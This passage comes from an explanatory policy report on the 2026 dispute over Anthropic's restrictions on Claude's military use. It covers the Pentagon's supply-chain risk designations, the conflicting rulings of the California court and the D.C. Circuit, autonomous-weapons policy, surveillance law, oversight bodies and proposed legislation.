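No statute appears to forbid the Pentagon from signing such a contract. Hegseth's January order requiring "any lawful use" language conflicts with the use restriction itself, but the order is department policy, which he or a successor could waive.

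## Can the government penalise a supplier that insists on restrictions?

No statute appears to stop the Pentagon from accepting a usage restriction, but a supplier that insists on one must be able to withstand the government's response. The mildest response is to buy from another supplier. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth threatened to go further, by either compelling Anthropic to supply Claude or designating it a supply-chain risk. He chose the designation, using two statutes. One court has since ruled against him under the first statute, and another has ruled for him under the second.

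### Buying from somebody else

US agencies have broad freedom to choose their suppliers. The Pentagon may make "any lawful use" a condition of its contracts and reject any company that refuses. Judge Rita Lin, who decided Anthropic's case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, noted that nobody disputed this. If Hegseth had done only that, Anthropic would have lost a direct agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, plus whatever it earned from Claude on the classified networks.

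The First Amendment limits this freedom a little. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that an agency generally can't cancel a contract to punish the contractor for speaking about a matter of public concern. Courts weigh the contractor's speech against the agency's interest in getting its work done, much as they do for government employees. A supplier that loses a contract only because it refused a term probably has no First Amendment claim. But suppliers often explain their refusals in public, and it can then be hard to tell whether the agency is reacting to the refusal or to the speech.

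An agency that wants to exclude a company from all future work normally has to suspend or debar it. The company gets notice and a chance to answer. The usual grounds are things like fraud or a record of failing to perform, but refusing a contract term isn't an obvious ground for debarment. A prime contractor also can't give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000 unless the subcontract is for an off-the-shelf product or the contractor has a compelling reason.

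### Compelling the supplier to sell

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put contracts needed for national defence ahead of their other work. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it against Anthropic, so no court has decided whether the Act lets the government obtain a model without its developer's restrictions.

The Defense Production Act would have suited this dispute poorly, because a typical order under the Act gives the government priority in buying something the company already sells, whereas the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted different terms. The Commerce Department's rules under the Act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, and that a Claude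 without trained-in refusals was a product it didn't make. The government could have replied that Anthropic had already loosened the policy for the Pentagon, so the terms were not fixed.

If such an order were valid, it would weaken a developer more than losing the customer would, because the developer could no longer openly refuse to supply its next model.

The threat ended up helping Anthropic in court. Judge Lin saw the same contradiction that Dario Amodei had pointed out in February and treated it as evidence that the Pentagon didn't really consider the company a danger.

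### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Congress passed the older of the two designation statutes, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, in 2010. Congress feared that a global technology industry would let enemies plant counterfeit parts or malicious code in military systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions describe the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The newer statute, section 4713 of Title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and is available to agencies generally.

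| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| To what end? | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise degrade a national security system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate an information-technology product or the data on it |
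| Does the supplier get a hearing first? | The statute doesn't require one | Yes, unless the agency head finds an urgent national security interest |
| Must the agency consider milder measures? | Yes, and it must explain its reasoning to Congress | Yes |
| Which court reviews the decision? | An ordinary federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

In both definitions, the word "maliciously" applies only to introducing an unwanted function. A supplier could arguably "manipulate" a product under section 4713 without meaning any harm, and because the section refers to "any person", the supplier need not be an enemy. But a general word like "manipulate" at the end of a list usually takes some of its meaning from the examples before it. Those examples are sabotage, planted functions and data theft, all of which a supplier would try to hide, whereas Anthropic published its restrictions and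 negotiated over them for months.

Before 2026 there was almost no precedent on this question. Lawfare, a website on national security law, found only one publicly reported use of either authority. In September 2025 the Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties, from intelligence contracts. No court had interpreted either statute, and no American company was known to have received a designation.

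### What the government did from 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and wrote that the government would "not do business with them again".

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also ordered that no company doing business with the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", a ban that neither statute mentions. Read literally, this would have applied to Amazon and Google, which sell to the Pentagon and host Claude, and would have covered even business unrelated to defence.

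Civilian agencies began to comply that day. On Saturday, 28 February, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, sent Anthropic stop-work orders the following week. In a message, the State Department told staff to cancel everything with the company and "strip them out as a sub".

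The Pentagon prepared its justification only after these announcements. Emil Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated Monday, 2 March, the next working day. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letters the next day. According to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*, there were two letters, one for each statute. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it didn't receive the full determination under section 4713 until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

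The Pentagon's chief information officer then issued a memorandum ordering the removal of Anthropic's products from all of the department's systems within 180 days. The memorandum also extended the prohibition to all current and future contracts with the defence industry. The District Court dates it 5 March, while Bot Mutiny, drawing on the appeals court's opinion, gives 6 March.

In court, the government's lawyers described a much narrower measure. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that they told Judge Lin the designation under section 3252 still let contractors use Claude for work that wasn't for the Pentagon. Under a general licence, they said, contractors could even use it to write software for one of the Pentagon's national security systems. The lawyers also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's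 ban on commercial dealings. But they refused to agree to an order blocking the ban, and as of late August Hegseth hadn't withdrawn it.

By then, the announcements had affected Anthropic's business. More than 100 business customers had asked the company what the measures meant for them, and one partner had switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars.

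### Judge Lin's ruling against the government

Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found chiefly that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

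The government answered that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Judge Lin didn't believe this. The Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for about two years while praising Claude and granting Anthropic security clearances, and its records show no concern about the company's trustworthiness until the dispute became public. The government also undercut its argument by saying in a filing that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, Anthropic couldn't have avoided the designation by accepting the term.

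She also decided that the government owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before it acted. The Constitution requires this when officials damage a company's reputation and take away a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal contracts. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier. In that case, the Pentagon had labelled Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, a "Chinese military company" without first showing it the unclassified evidence and letting it reply.

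Judge Lin's reading of section 3252 matters most for usage restrictions. She held that Congress was aiming at "covert acts or hacks", and that a company does neither when it openly takes a position on its contract. On her reading, a technology supplier doesn't become an adversary of the United States by asking awkward questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms. If it did, she thought, the statute would barely limit the Secretary.

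The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the statute and its own rules require. Hegseth said that milder measures weren't available, but nothing in the record shows that anyone had considered them, and he didn't discuss the question in his letters to congressional committees. The rules assign the risk assessment to the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

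Anthropic won in part, but Judge Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and its claims against several agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim steps.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the government

Anthropic had to challenge the section 4713 designation separately in the D.C. Circuit, because Congress gave that court sole authority to review such decisions. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the challenge. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". In the order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they already attributed the designation to Anthropic's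 refusal rather than its public statements.

Anthropic had also asked the Pentagon to reconsider, and the Pentagon answered in early June. It evidently kept the designation, since Anthropic's second petition joined the first that month. On 25 September the same three judges rejected both petitions, two to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that section 4713 covers. He relied on the limits that Anthropic admits training into Claude, the model's past refusals of government requests, and the dispute over Claude's use in a military operation. On this reading of the section, a supplier can "manipulate" a product without meaning to harm the customer.

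There is a sensible argument for this. If a model refuses a request during a missile attack, the crew is in the same danger whether the model's developer acted out of malice or conscience. A statute meant to protect military systems might reasonably be based on the risk to the system, regardless of the supplier's reasons.

But the argument applies to far more than Anthropic's two restrictions. Every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI's agreement gives the company full discretion over filters on a live service. If training a model to refuse some requests is enough to meet the definition, almost any AI supplier meets it, and the Secretary decides which of them to exclude. The contract dispute over an overseas operation narrows the argument slightly, but Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it didn't object to that use.

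Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. He thinks statements members of Congress made while considering the 2018 Act point to a different kind of threat. The complaint is fair, but judges differ on how much weight such statements deserve, and the words "any person" are in the statute itself.

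The majority also rejected both of Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by notifying the company promptly and then giving it a fair chance to contest the decision. It rejected the free speech claim because it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

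Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she would not have stretched the definition of a supply-chain risk to cover Anthropic. In April she had sat on the panel that refused to suspend the designation, but her vote then evidently did not mean she thought the designation was lawful.

### How can both rulings stand?

The two courts were reviewing different decisions under different statutes. Judge Lin could not review the section 4713 designation, and the D.C. Circuit wasn't reviewing Trump's order or the section 3252 designation. Openly insisting on a restriction may not count as an adversary subverting a system under section 3252, but may still count as a person manipulating a product under section 4713. The rulings on notice are also consistent, at least formally, because section 4713 allows an agency to act before giving notice in an urgent case, and Judge Lin found no urgency in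 hers.

The findings about motive are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, and both courts looked to the same memorandum from Michael for the Pentagon's reasons. Judge Lin concluded that the real cause was Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that it was Anthropic's refusal of the term. A government can have two motives, or different motives for different acts, but it's less plausible that Hegseth was punishing speech when he signed one letter and merely managing a risk when he signed the other.

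As a result, Anthropic can sell to civilian agencies and do ordinary business with defence contractors, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems.

| Measure | Legal position after the two rulings |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to federal agencies | Judge Lin found it unlawful and barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic | Judge Lin found it unlawful, and the government concedes that no statute supports it |
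| Designation under section 3252 | Judge Lin found it unlawful and decided to set it aside |
| Designation under section 4713 | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit and still in force |

Hegseth's section 4713 designation covers only the Pentagon's purchasing and its contractors' work for it, although other agencies can also use the statute. This helps explain how the General Services Administration could expand its agreement with Anthropic in October while the Pentagon was still moving its work to other models.

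On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision, either through the same three judges or through the full court. Its petition makes four arguments, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). These include that the majority's rule gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", and that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Anthropic also argues that the decision conflicts with the D.C. Circuit's own precedents, probably including the Hesai ruling.

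The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, though, and full courts grant very few such requests.

In the California case, the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit in April against Judge Lin's first order suspending the measures. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. It is unclear whether the government has appealed against her August judgment. If the Ninth Circuit does rule, it could disagree with the D.C. Circuit about Hegseth's motives, which would make the Supreme Court more likely to take the case.

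### Will other suppliers still set terms?

Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit and one supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included civil liberties groups, retired officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. The briefs show that the designation alarmed many people, but they are weak evidence about what suppliers will do.

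The brief from TechNet (2026) and three other trade associations is more relevant because their members sell to the government. In the California case, the same groups reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said members feared similar treatment without any "findings or process". One of the four, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), repeated the concern after the September ruling. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. These associations have an interest in limiting the Pentagon's power over suppliers, but they also want to stay on good terms with it, so their complaints carry some weight.

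The government's supporters think the ruling only confirmed a buyer's ordinary rights. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, says the court endorsed Hegseth's central point that the Pentagon needn't rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. That point is hard to dispute, but the Pentagon could have acted on it by changing suppliers. With a designation, the Pentagon also tells the supplier's other customers not to use its product in their Pentagon work.

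Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of the difference. Suppose that "several billion dollars" means $2 billion, and that a supplier which insists on a restriction will certainly lose a $200 million contract. A 10% chance of designation then adds an expected loss of

0.1 × $2 billion = $200 million,

which doubles the price of insisting. The true figure is probably lower now. Anthropic's estimate covered all of the government's measures together, including the ban on contractors' commercial dealings that the government no longer defends in court.

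Contractors' caution could still make the designation costly for Anthropic. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that attorneys at the law firm Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that stopped would be doing more than the government's lawyers said the section 3252 designation required. But dropping Claude could cost the contractor less than proving that it was never used in Pentagon work.

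According to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, the ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. But silence wouldn't protect a supplier under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, because the court said the refusal itself was the reason for the exclusion. A supplier worried about Michael's memorandum and the appeals court's opinion has reason both to keep quiet and to accept the term. Keeping quiet has another drawback, since public criticism got OpenAI's surveillance clause amended.

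That amendment is also the best evidence that the designation hasn't ended bargaining over restrictions. OpenAI announced the tighter wording on 2 March, three days after Hegseth's post, but it had already agreed to "all lawful purposes", and it presented the new limits as consistent with existing law. A supplier can apparently still ask for restrictions if it first accepts that principle and lets the Pentagon say that the resulting terms don't restrict it.

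Anthropic has kept its two restrictions. The government pointed out in court that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen in the months after the designation, but Judge Lin gave this little weight because her order had suspended most of the measures by then. Anthropic can survive losing the Pentagon as a customer because it has many customers outside government. A start-up that sells drone software mainly to the military could not, and its lawyers would probably tell it to accept the term before anyone mentioned a designation. If that happens, the effect will be almost invisible, because nobody reports restrictions that suppliers decided not to request.

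The D.C. Circuit's reading also affects which restrictions a supplier will dare to propose. An expiring licence, a filter that blocks requests or a refusal trained into the weights would each let a developer limit a model after installation, but these limits also most resemble manipulating a product's "function, use, or operation". A promise in a contract looks less like manipulation, but the developer can do little to enforce it. The Pentagon's earlier agreement to Anthropic's restrictions didn't protect the company, so other suppliers can't rely on such an agreement either. A supplier could ask the Pentagon to state in the contract that it has tested the listed limits and doesn't regard them as a supply-chain risk. The statement would be useful evidence in court, although it probably couldn't stop a later Secretary from using the statute.

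## Which laws and overseers limit use after deployment?

When a supplier accepts an all-lawful-uses clause, public law sets the limits on use. Those limits still apply after the developer loses access to its model, but the executive branch wrote many of the rules and can change them without Congress's approval.

| Rule | What it covers | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Unreasonable searches and seizures | Only a constitutional amendment, though courts decide what counts as a search |
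| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | Wiretaps and similar collection for intelligence, mostly in the US or through US companies | Congress |
| Executive Order 12333 | Intelligence work in general | The president |
| Department of Defense Manual 5240.01 | How the Pentagon's intelligence units handle information about Americans | The secretary, with the Attorney General's approval |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | The secretary or deputy secretary |
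| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) | AI in national security work | The president |

### Does the Pentagon ban fully autonomous weapons?

The Pentagon has no such ban. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator watches and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

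Most autonomous weapons must pass two senior reviews. Before formal development, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check that the weapon is designed to keep each engagement within the time and area its commander intended, and to break off or request further input if it can't. Before the weapon enters service, the vice chairman and two under secretaries check that it has passed realistic tests, that operators can switch its functions on and off, and that someone will monitor it for changes that could cause failures.

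Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack, as long as they fire at objects and not people. Defenses against the missile and drone attacks that Emil Michael raised with Anthropic would mostly fall under this exemption, so the two sides could have adopted an exception from the Pentagon's own policy.

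The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", and the directive sets no time limit on a waiver. When the Pentagon issued the 2023 version, an official said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported.

The directive also does not require a person to approve each strike. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the earlier policy. OpenAI's contract limit on autonomous weapons could therefore have little effect, because it applies only where law or policy "requires human control".

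### How much human judgment is appropriate?

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting. This is reasonable for a policy that covers both missile defence and armed drones in a city, but it gives an inspector very little to measure.

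The line between the two categories of weapon is also unclear. In Just Security's example, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks, it's hard to say whether a human selected those targets or the drones did.

A weapon can also change category with no change to its hardware. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but its operators have had to approve each attack. A unit could make the drone autonomous by no longer requiring that approval. The directive forbids this without senior approval, but somebody outside the unit would need its orders or logs to find out.

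A large language model may fall outside the directive, which excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that isn't a weapon system. If a model recommends 300 targets in an hour and one officer approves them all, the officer has 12 seconds for each. The weapons that strike those targets can still count as semi-autonomous, because the officer formally selected every target. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation would fall. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which would bring models that recommend targets under the directive.

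Military lawyers also have to review each weapon before the Pentagon buys or modifies it. They check it against domestic and international law, particularly the law of war, which requires armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians and forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. A weapon that can't meet those rules in normal use is unlawful even if the directive permits it. But the reviewers work for the department that wants the weapon, and a review before purchase can't show how units will later use it.

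If a weapon's algorithms change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them, the weapon needs a new senior review before development and another before fielding. Installing a new generation of a language model in an autonomous weapon could well require this. The Pentagon would then have to review the model again at about the time its developer had a chance to renegotiate.

Outsiders know little about how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. In 2023 officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive doesn't apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has had an active role in armed drone operations.

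### The president's June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, though a 2023 law requires it to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days.

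A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite of the rules, particularly if it shortened testing or limited human judgment (Gallego, 2026). An annual review could keep the rules current with the technology, but it also gives each secretary a regular opportunity to loosen them.

The memorandum bars national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". This adds no new restriction, because unlawful surveillance was already illegal. The memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court. It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance, which Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, contrast with accountability to an outside regulator.

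NSPM-11 also shows how easily a president can remove a limit. It rescinded President Biden's October 2024 memorandum and the associated guidance, which had barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, says the new memorandum offers only "lip service" to civil liberties.

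The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year.

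Nguyen and Horowitz summarise this as a duty to drop AI companies that repeatedly limit government use. The wording is somewhat narrower, since it concerns a company's ability to interfere with a system. Anthropic had only a contractual promise and could not interfere with a deployed Claude Gov model. OpenAI can interfere, because it runs the filters on its own service. Whether OpenAI's arrangement complies depends on which items in the list the words about knowledge and approval apply to. If they apply to every item, the Pentagon can approve a filter that blocks requests. If they apply only to modifying a system, the wording bars suppliers from having any power to block requests, and also rules out an expiring licence.

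### What surveillance law covers

Under the Fourth Amendment, the government usually needs a judge's warrant to search a home or listen to a phone call. The Supreme Court had long held that people lose this protection for records they hand to a company, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it made an exception by five votes to four, ruling that police generally need a warrant to demand a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company, because those records reveal so much about the person's life.

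FISA, which Congress passed in 1978, governs wiretaps for intelligence. To target someone in the United States, the government must persuade a special court that the person is probably working for a foreign power. Section 702, added in 2008, lets agencies target foreigners abroad through American companies without a separate order for each target. The agencies also collect the messages Americans send to those foreigners. The court approves the agencies' procedures once a year, and Congress must renew section 702 every few years, which gives lawmakers regular chances to tighten it.

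Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, covers intelligence work that FISA doesn't reach, including most collection abroad. An agency may gather information about Americans only by following procedures that its head has issued and the Attorney General has approved. The procedures for the Pentagon's intelligence units are in Manual 5240.01, from 2016. A unit must reasonably believe that it needs the information for an authorised mission, and the information must fit one of several categories.

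One of those categories is publicly available information, which the manual defines to include anything the public can get "by subscription or purchase".

### How buying data avoids the warrant

An agency can buy location records that it would need a warrant to demand. Phone apps often sell their users' locations to data brokers, who resell the data to advertisers, investors and governments. *Carpenter* concerned an order that forced a phone company to hand over records. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think the ruling required a warrant to buy such data. FISA mostly regulates interception and compulsion, and a purchase involves neither. The manual may treat the purchased data as public.

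The Defense Intelligence Agency kept location records from inside the United States in a separate database, and staff needed special permission to search them. The agency told Wyden that it had given permission five times in two and a half years. This safeguard is fairly strict, but the agency created it and could abolish it.

The manual wouldn't cover the regional command's unit that bought phone-location records to protect its bases, because the unit isn't part of an intelligence agency. A 1980 Pentagon directive restricts what such units may gather about civilians, but allows them to gather information needed to protect bases. The unit's lawyers would probably approve at least part of the project.

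The law mostly regulates how the government obtains information, and regulates what it does with that information much less. When people had to do the analysis, the labor required also limited how much the government could do. Suppose, using invented rates, that an analyst needs half an hour to work out from a phone's movements who owns it and whom the owner meets, and that a model can do the same work for five cents. Analysts would need 500,000 hours to examine a million phones, which is about 250 people working for a year. The model would do it for $50,000. The law would be the same in both cases, but only an agency using the model could afford to examine everybody.

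A model can also match names to records that contain only device numbers. Advisers to the Director of National Intelligence warned in a 2022 report that agencies could use purchased data to identify everyone who attended a protest.

A court might eventually extend *Carpenter* to data that agencies buy, since its reasoning, that a long record of movements reveals more than any single point in it, applies just as well to that data. But somebody has to bring the case. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to section 702 because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government had intercepted their messages, and people in a secret database would have the same difficulty. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate didn't pass it.

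### Who can check compliance on a classified network?

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can do | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general | Almost anything in the department, unless the secretary blocks an inquiry on security grounds | Investigate, demand documents, recommend changes | President Trump dismissed the incumbent in January 2025 |
| Congressional committees | Classified reports and briefings, mostly prepared by the agencies | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas, withhold money, change the law | Active on autonomous weapons in 2026 |
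| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Applications and compliance reports under FISA | Refuse approval, order changes | Has no say over bought data or Order 12333 |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Counterterrorism programmes, including classified records | Advise and publish reports | Lost its quorum in January 2025 |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever their jobs show them | Report to an inspector general or a committee | Reprisals through security clearances are hard to fight |

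The inspector general is the best placed of these to examine how a unit uses an AI model, since the office has cleared investigators inside the department. If the secretary blocks an inquiry, Congress must be told. The office has also reviewed a project similar to the regional command's, a Pentagon database of possible threats to bases called TALON. In 2005 NBC News revealed that the database included peaceful anti-war meetings. The inspector general reported in 2007 that the Pentagon had gathered the reports lawfully but had broken its own rule requiring it to decide within 90 days whether it could keep them. The Pentagon closed the database that year. The inspector general's review was useful, but it came only after journalists had found the problem.

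The independence of the Pentagon's inspector general is now in some doubt. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone. Fear of dismissal may make a successor less willing to report that a project the secretary favours broke the rules.

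The best-documented case of overseers finding a breach in records comes from the surveillance court. In an April 2022 opinion, which the government released a year later, the court described a pattern of improper searches of section 702 data by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), with more than 278,000 over several years. Staff had looked up 133 people arrested during the protests after George Floyd's murder, and one analyst had searched for the names of over 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers thought only eight of those names had enough connection to foreign influence to justify a search.

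The reviewers could find these searches because the FBI's system had logged them. The bureau then changed the system so that staff had to opt in to searching section 702 data and needed a lawyer's approval for large batches. Its searches about Americans fell from roughly 3 million in 2021 to about 119,000 in 2022, though part of the drop may reflect fewer large batch searches rather than fewer violations. The court had leverage because the government needs its approval every year. An AI model on a classified network could produce similar logs, but when the data is bought, no court can demand the logs or withhold approval if they show problems.

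The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board might have been the natural body to study how the government uses AI to analyze data it buys, at least in counterterrorism. The board needs three of its five members to act formally, but the administration removed three in January 2025, leaving one. Without new appointments, it can't open new reviews or issue official reports.

Congress can see and do more than the other overseers, but it usually depends on the Pentagon to volunteer information. A law from December 2024 requires the Pentagon to report each year, until 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, but no comparable report covers language models. A senator in the minority can ask questions but, unlike a committee chair, can't follow up with a subpoena. In his letter, for example, Gallego asked Hegseth six questions, including how a new directive would prevent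 autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, and requested answers by 26 June (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026).

Employees with clearances, including many who work for contractors, can lawfully report concerns to an inspector general or, through set procedures, to the intelligence committees. OpenAI's cleared staff might be able to use this route if they saw the regional command's project. But the law protects people mainly when they report illegality, waste or abuse of authority. If the project was lawful and only broke OpenAI's surveillance clause, a report probably wouldn't qualify.

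Every overseer in the table checks whether the government has obeyed the law and its own policies, not whether it has kept a promise to a supplier. The fourth premise of the threshold argument, that nobody else will enforce a restriction, is therefore nearly true when a use is lawful but the developer prohibits it. It is false when the use is also illegal, although enforcement tends to be late and depends on someone having kept a record.

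Ryan wants developers with government contracts to publish which safeguards their contracts include and which they have waived. The committees would then know what to ask about, and the disclosures wouldn't reveal any operation. Developers could publish this without a new law if their contracts allowed it.

### What has Congress proposed?

Congress's main means of limiting military AI in 2026 is the defence authorisation bill, which it has passed every year for decades. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. That version would put the senior review from Directive 3000.09 into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it alone.

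The Senate text also adds requirements for "human judgment." Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets, and the Pentagon would log failures and near misses in one place. The bill would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban fully autonomous weapons, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the legislation still does not define human judgment.

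The records of target selection would probably be most useful to an overseer, because they would show whether an officer who approved 300 targets had looked at any of them. But the bill gives much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, and the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Most of the text comes from a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It also includes much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, whose provision is meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The committee left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand that would also have kept AI out of nuclear targeting.

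The Senate committee's text is less specific about surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. The bill text from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) requires human oversight to ensure that operations follow "long-standing frameworks" for Americans' privacy. Those frameworks let agencies buy location records without a warrant, and the requirement would not change that. Congress therefore seems more willing to write something like Anthropic's restriction on weapons into law than something like Anthropic's restriction on surveillance.

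The House version is shorter and directs the Pentagon to update its own policy and consider many of the same issues, which leaves the decisions to the secretary. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by 15 October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had only passed committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a draft dated 8 December, combines the defence bill with the year's intelligence authorisation, but Congress had not passed it by that date. The Senate committee's AI rules will bind the Pentagon only if both chambers pass, and the president signs, a text that includes them.

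### Britain and the European Union

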